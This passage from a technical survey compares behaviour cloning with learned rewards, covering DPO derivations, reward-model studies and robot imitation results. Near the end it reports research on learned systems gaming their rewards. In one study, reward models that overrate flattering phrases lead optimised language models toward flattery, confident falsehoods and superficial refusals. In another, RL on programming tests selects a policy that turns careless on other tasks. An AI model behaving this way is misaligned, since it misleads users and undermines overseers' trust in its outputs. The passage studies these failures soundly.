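Suppose the learner can observe drivers with the bridge open and with the bridge closed, and must then plan for a landslide that sends drivers from the detour back to S. The learner cannot tell from either map how the detour's reward is divided among its roads. A million more demonstrations on these maps would nearly eliminate the first part of the bound but leave the second unchanged. Choosing well which of the available environments to query also helps only with the first part. To reduce the second, the designer must provide a more informative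 environment. Without the limit B, the second part could be arbitrarily large, as Skalse and Abate's result requires.

### A thousand unseen environments

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random decision problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations. Methods that used several environments had ten available, while the others had one of the ten, picked at random. In a "uniformly diverse" set, all the environments were about equally different from each other, while an "arbitrarily diverse" set included some near-duplicates and some environments very different from the rest.

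This table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs:

| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, warm-up then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Reward, environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |
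| Clone, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With one source environment, the clone beat the learned reward in both columns, even though the reward learner could plan afresh for each unseen environment while the clone kept its old policy. A wrong reward can be worse than no adaptation, because the planner optimizes for rewards the expert never cared about.

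In the uniformly diverse set, most of the improvement came from having several environments. Taking turns among them cut the reward learner's loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and choosing them actively lowered it only slightly more, to 2.86. RIME also benefited from the variety, reaching 4.91 with a single fixed policy and no reward. Much of the apparent advantage of rewards over cloning in this column therefore came from using ten environments instead of one.

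The choice of environment mattered much more in the arbitrarily diverse set. Taking the environments in turn gave a loss of 19.59, hardly better than a clone trained in one environment, because many of the demonstrations were redundant. RIME did worse than that clone. Active choice reduced the loss to 12.63 by concentrating on the most isolated environment and on those whose rewards transferred well to the rest of the set. The version without a warm-up, which the theorem doesn't cover, had the lowest losses in both columns. When Villin and colleagues made all the training environments equivalent, every method performed similarly, including the imitation methods.

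The tests were much simpler than controlling a robot or a car. The learners worked with small tables of states and exact calculations, and the reward was linear, with a separate weight for every state–action pair, so it could not generalize to states missing from the table. Villin and colleagues suggest learning the features with a neural network but have not tested this. The simulated expert also chose its actions by the formula the learners assumed, with the right noise level. If a real expert deviates from that formula, the theory adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal under the assumed model.

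Another experiment, with 100 random mazes of 49 squares, shows how much the method relies on that formula. Active choice without a warm-up needed only 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal, which Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule tends to avoid because all policies do about equally badly there. These mazes help the learner because the simulated expert wanders at random when it can't reach a goal, so the learner can infer that the squares within reach are all worth the same. A person in a blocked maze might instead stand by the wall nearest the goal or give up, and the learner would conclude that the person liked the square where they stopped.

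## Imitation and learned rewards in large models (2022–2026)

The largest systems that learn from human examples today are language models and the robot controllers built on them. Developers often train the same model with both cloning and a learned reward, so researchers can compare the two methods at a scale earlier work could not reach.

### Cloning text and scoring it

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds one token. After training the model on ordinary text, developers usually fine-tune it on answers that people have written, making each token of those answers as probable as possible. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning with log loss.

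Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A reward model, often a copy of the fine-tuned network that outputs a single number, learns a score r(x,y) for the answer y to the prompt x. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual assumption about these comparisons, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x,y₁) / (exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂))

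The soft-optimal driver's choice between two routes follows the same formula. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise the average of

r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Here π_ref is the fine-tuned model from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Without the penalty, the new policy might produce answers unlike any the reward model was trained to score.

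Long Ouyang and colleagues used this recipe in 2022 to train language models to follow instructions. The reward comes from comparisons, so this isn't IRL from demonstrations. But it raises the same question of why to learn a reward first when the same data could train the policy directly.

### A policy that is also a reward function

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward model is unnecessary in principle. For one prompt, the learner has to choose a probability for each answer. With a multiplier c for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, the derivative of the objective with respect to π(y|x) must be zero:

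r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β + c = 0

Solving for the policy gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all answers. This resembles the path formula of maximum-entropy IRL, except that the probabilities stay close to the reference model's instead of as even as possible. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

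r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is very hard to compute because Z(x) sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore replaces the reward in that formula with β log(π/π_ref) and trains the policy to maximise the probability of the recorded comparisons.

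Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, with rewards of 2 and 0. The reference model chooses A 20% of the time, and β = 1. The best policy then chooses A about 65% of the time. Working backwards from these probabilities gives rewards of log(0.65/0.20) ≈ 1.18 for A and log(0.35/0.80) ≈ −0.82 for B. Both are about 0.82 below the true rewards, so the difference between them is still 2.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this form can represent any reward function, up to differences that the comparisons cannot reveal, so in principle DPO loses no generality. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as a standard reinforcement learning pipeline at summarising and single-turn dialogue, and better at controlling sentiment.

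For answers to a fixed set of prompts, a policy and a reward function differ mostly in notation. Given the reference model and β, each determines the other, up to a constant added to the reward for each prompt.

The identity doesn't determine whether a policy network or a separate reward network transfers better, because it holds separately for each prompt and training covers only some prompts. On a new prompt, both networks have to extrapolate, and either could be more accurate. If the policy is wrong there, the reward it implies is wrong too. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO compares with an explicit reward outside the training distribution.

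Writing a single answer also involves nothing like the closed bridge. Adding a token to a text always has the same result, so changing the prompt changes only the starting state. In a longer interaction, however, the missing number for each prompt may matter. If a tutor's answer affects which question a pupil asks next, comparisons between answers to the same question don't show which question is better to reach, just as the driver's choices didn't reveal the potential at each place.

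### Why the detour through a reward can help

Training a reward model on comparisons and then training a policy on that reward usually gives better language models than DPO on the same data, even though this two-step process cannot add information to the comparisons and may lose some. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

They first proved that both routes end at the same policy under ideal conditions, where the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the available policies imply and training finds the best solution at each stage. They then looked for a difference in a controlled experiment, in which Pythia language models learned from human comparisons how to summarise posts.

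One method applied DPO directly to the human comparisons. The second trained a reward model on those comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned network. The policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest and lowest. Both methods therefore used the same optimiser. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second method's win rate was 10–12 percentage points higher, whether the researchers used all the comparisons or only a small fraction. The second method could also improve a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons.

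Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations:

| Proposed reason for the gap | What they found |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples add information | The reward model that ranks them learned only from the original comparisons |
| The reward route stays closer to the reference model | The gap remained when both routes used the same penalty |
| Extra samples make a good policy easier to find | Fresh samples for nearly three times as much prompt data barely helped |
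| Reward models make better use of varied data | The gain remained when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar text |

Each of the proposed reasons may still explain part of the gap, but none explains all of it. The last one mainly replaces the original question with another, since it is still unclear why a reward model should be more accurate when it has the same data and nearly the same network as the policy.

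Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a learner can learn the reward from examples showing that reaching the goal without going through a wall beats anything else, but to learn the policy it has to find out which way to go in every cell. If networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples, the comparisons may be enough to learn to judge summaries well but not to write them well. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward function.

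This is a modern version of the claim that rewards are succinct. Ng and Russell implicitly assumed there were far fewer rewards to consider than policies. Here the two networks are about the same size, so the explanation relies on the further assumption that training favours simple functions. Swamy and colleagues cite several theories of why it might, but do not prove that it does for these networks.

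They did find indirect evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. When they sampled several summaries from the policy and kept the one with the highest score, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

They also predicted that the gap would disappear if judging and writing were about equally hard, and tested this in two ways:

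- They asked for two-word summaries, which need almost no planning. The reward route improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most.
- They scored each summary by how many of its words appeared, in order, in a particular human-written summary. A judge then has to know that summary, and a writer who knows it can simply copy it. The reward route gave no improvement.

Another round of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly in the second test, so the policy had not already reached the maximum. These tests support the explanation, but they all involve summarising, and they changed more than the difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries may also leave less room for improvement of any kind.

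Swamy and colleagues point out that deriving a policy from rewards is much harder than deriving rewards from a policy. The log-probabilities of tokens in a policy behave like the values Q(s,a), which include everything that follows an action, so DPO has to learn something as complicated as the policy. On the road map, the Q-values for the bridge and the detour are 8 and 6. Turning them into choices takes one formula, but computing them from the rewards requires planning through the whole map.

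### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Other researchers have applied IRL to the written answers that SFT trains on. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) defends this approach with the classical argument that a cloned policy's mistakes accumulate. It adds that a learned reward lets a model depart from the demonstrations in ways that still fit their intent.

The first part of this argument is weaker for language models than for robots. SFT uses log loss, for which Foster and colleagues proved a bound without the quadratic penalty. Swamy and colleagues also note that practice helps a learner mainly by teaching it to recover from mistakes, but an ordinary language model can't delete a bad token.

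The form of the reward also matters. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, SFT is already a form of IRL. Let Q score each token, and let V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), as for a soft-optimal expert with σ = 1. Without discounting, each token's implied reward is Q(s,a) − V(s′), where s′ is the text after adding that token. One IRL method, inverse soft-Q learning, maximises the total reward of the demonstration minus the value of the prompt:

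Σ [Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s₀)

The text is worth nothing further once it ends, so regrouping the terms gives

Σ [Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t)] = Σ log π(a_t|s_t)

This is the objective that SFT maximises. IRL with an unrestricted reward therefore recovers the cloned policy, much as Ho and Ermon found for adversarial imitation. Improving on that policy requires something else, such as practice or a restriction on the reward. *Beyond Imitation* extracts a reward for each token from the cloned policy, measures it relative to a baseline, and uses it for further reinforcement learning.

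*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a term to the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) objective that ties the value of each token to the value of the text that follows. It reports better task performance and more varied answers than plain SFT. Swamy and colleagues cite it among several studies in which such methods beat next-token prediction, and regard those results as further support for learning a reward model first.

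*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests transfer more directly. It adapts adversarial IRL to reasoning, so the model learns a reward from experts' worked solutions and then trains on its own attempts. On school mathematics, medical reasoning and a broad set of academic questions, the learned rewards often produced better models than SFT. When a model wrote 16 answers and the reward was used to choose among them, accuracy rose by up to 17.4 percentage points. The rewards also transferred to other tasks and other language models in most settings, which is some of the best evidence for transferable rewards in language models.

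In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) took succinctness more literally by representing the reward as computer code. A language model writes candidate reward functions, and an evolutionary search improves them by checking how well they fit recordings of an expert. These rewards trained strong policies for simulated robots, a grid world with written instructions, and tasks on Android phones. A person can also read and correct the code. A line that wrongly gave a reward of 4 for taking the bridge road would be much easier to spot than the same mistake spread across a neural network.

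### Practice with a given reward

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) appears to give strong evidence that training with rewards transfers better than imitation. It compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on a visual navigation task and a card game in which the model had to combine numbers to reach a target. The researchers then changed the tasks' rules or appearance, for example by counting face cards as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10. Models trained by reinforcement learning adapted to the changes, while those trained by SFT tended to apply the old rules.

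But the researchers defined the reward in this study by specifying what counted as a correct outcome, so the result doesn't show that a reward inferred from demonstrations would transfer. They also began with a round of SFT before reinforcement learning, because otherwise the format of the model's answers was too unstable for training to work.

The result may depend as much on the data as on the method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples. It also cites work in which SFT on a stronger model's outputs matched or beat reinforcement learning.

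Reinforcement learning can also generalise badly. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Rauba, Basart and Wells (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to build language models that behave like a mixture of policies, each of which can act differently on different tasks. Suppose one policy is careful everywhere, while another is slightly better at programming tests but careless elsewhere. Reinforcement learning on programming tests makes the second policy more common because it earns more reward, so the model also becomes more careless on other tasks. They observed this kind of selection and built examples in which the failure appeared on tasks outside the training set or at a different time. Because they designed the models to fail, their experiments show how such failures can arise but not how common they are.

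### When the policy leaves the reward model's data

The conditions in which a reward model is used can change even if the prompts stay the same, because training the policy changes the answers the reward model has to score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's answers.

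The gap can be large even for a reward model that does well in ordinary tests. Suppose 1 in 100 answers contains a flattering phrase that makes the reward model score the answer far too highly. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so the fault can lower accuracy on random pairs by at most about 2 percentage points. But a system that writes 25 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will have a flattering answer to choose from 22% of the time. With 100 answers, this rises to 63%. Choosing by score favours the answers that the reward model overrates, even when they are too rare to have much effect on a random test.

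*From Approximation to Emergence* lists long-winded answers, confident falsehoods and superficial refusals as typical results. It also warns that high average accuracy can hide systematic failures on some kinds of prompt or for a minority of raters.

Tests from 2026 give mixed evidence on how well learned rewards handle new inputs. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) used general, Reddit-style prompts to train a function that guides a language model's choices as it writes, then tested it on prompts from another dialogue dataset and on prompts designed to get harmful answers. The method beat the alternatives on both, as scored by another reward model. Human ratings would be stronger evidence, because the result may partly reflect mistakes that the two models share.

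Learned rewards for robots have similar difficulties. *GIFT* (2026) warns that they can give arbitrary or misleading scores when a robot encounters new objects or layouts. The paper proposes basing the reward on what the person intends rather than on patterns that happened to hold in training.

*Rewarding DINO* (2026) presents a reward model that scores a robot's progress from images and a written goal. The paper distinguishes several ways that new conditions can differ from training. A reworded goal should be easy to handle because training included several wordings. Scoring a robot closing a drawer, after training only on robots opening one, is harder because the model has to understand what the new goal means. The paper credits the model's pretrained image and language networks for much of the generalisation it found. Its test on images of a real robot was only qualitative.

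### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Some of the best evidence for cloned policies now comes from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The model is basically a cloned policy with the instruction as an extra input. It first generates a small subtask in text, such as "pick up the plate", and then outputs the movements to carry it out.

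The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robots and captioned images from the web. Black and colleagues then tested the model in three real homes that were not in the training data. It consistently succeeded at putting dishes in sinks, clothes in laundry baskets and items in drawers, which usually took 2 to 5 minutes.

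They also varied the number of homes in the mobile-robot data from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of examples the same. Performance generally improved with more homes, and the model trained on 104 homes did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. Both models did much worse without the data from other sources.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's summary of this work, gives success rates for two sets of tasks in rooms outside the training data. Only the second set was designed to include unfamiliar kinds of objects:

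| Training data | Standard tasks | Putting named objects in a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| No web data | 82% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| No data from fixed robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The rates are averages over subtasks, not whole tasks. If each of six dishes had an independent 83% chance of reaching the sink, the robot would clear all six only 33% of the time. The model also had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, couldn't see a spill when its arm blocked its view, and sometimes kept opening and closing a drawer.

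Still, these results are strong evidence that copied behaviour can be useful in new places. The rooms and objects changed, but the robots and the laws of physics stayed the same, and a policy can learn to cope with that kind of change from a broad enough set of demonstrations. No one trained a robot on a reward inferred from the same demonstrations for comparison, so the tests don't show that cloning transfers better.

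The company later added rewards to make its robots faster and more reliable. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, argue that a policy trained only by imitation can at best be as good as its demonstrations. Their robots practised tasks while people labelled each attempt a success or failure and sometimes took over to correct mistakes. The training then has three parts:

1. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain before success.
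2. The system uses these predictions to mark actions that led to more progress than expected.
3. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, with the mark as an extra input. At run time, the robot asks for actions of the marked kind.

On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. As in the card game, the system was given its reward, in this case by people who judged the outcomes. It stored what it learned in a value function and a policy, not in a reward function that another robot could plan with.

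*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) returned to imitation but used a much wider range of recordings, including failures and attempts by the robots from the previous project. Each recording had labels for its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. At run time, the user asks for high speed, top quality and no mistakes. This single model matched the specialist models trained with rewards at making espresso, and completed more laundry and box-building tasks per hour than they did. Removing either the labels or the robots' own attempts made it worse. Part of its skill therefore came from rewards, although the model itself was trained only by imitation.

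The model also followed instructions of three to six steps in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms better than its predecessors. Ai and colleagues then asked it to reverse a familiar task by putting rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish bin. Earlier models tended to repeat what they had seen, while this one was much better at following the instruction. A policy that takes the goal as an input can therefore adapt to some new goals without a reward function.

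In the hardest transfer, to a different robot body, the model folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data. The company reported an 80% success rate, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization flaws included*. Ai and colleagues say this matched skilled human operators trying the task by remote control on those arms for the first time. The arms are longer and much heavier than those in most of the training data and need a different way of handling the cloth, so copying another robot's exact movements would not have been enough.
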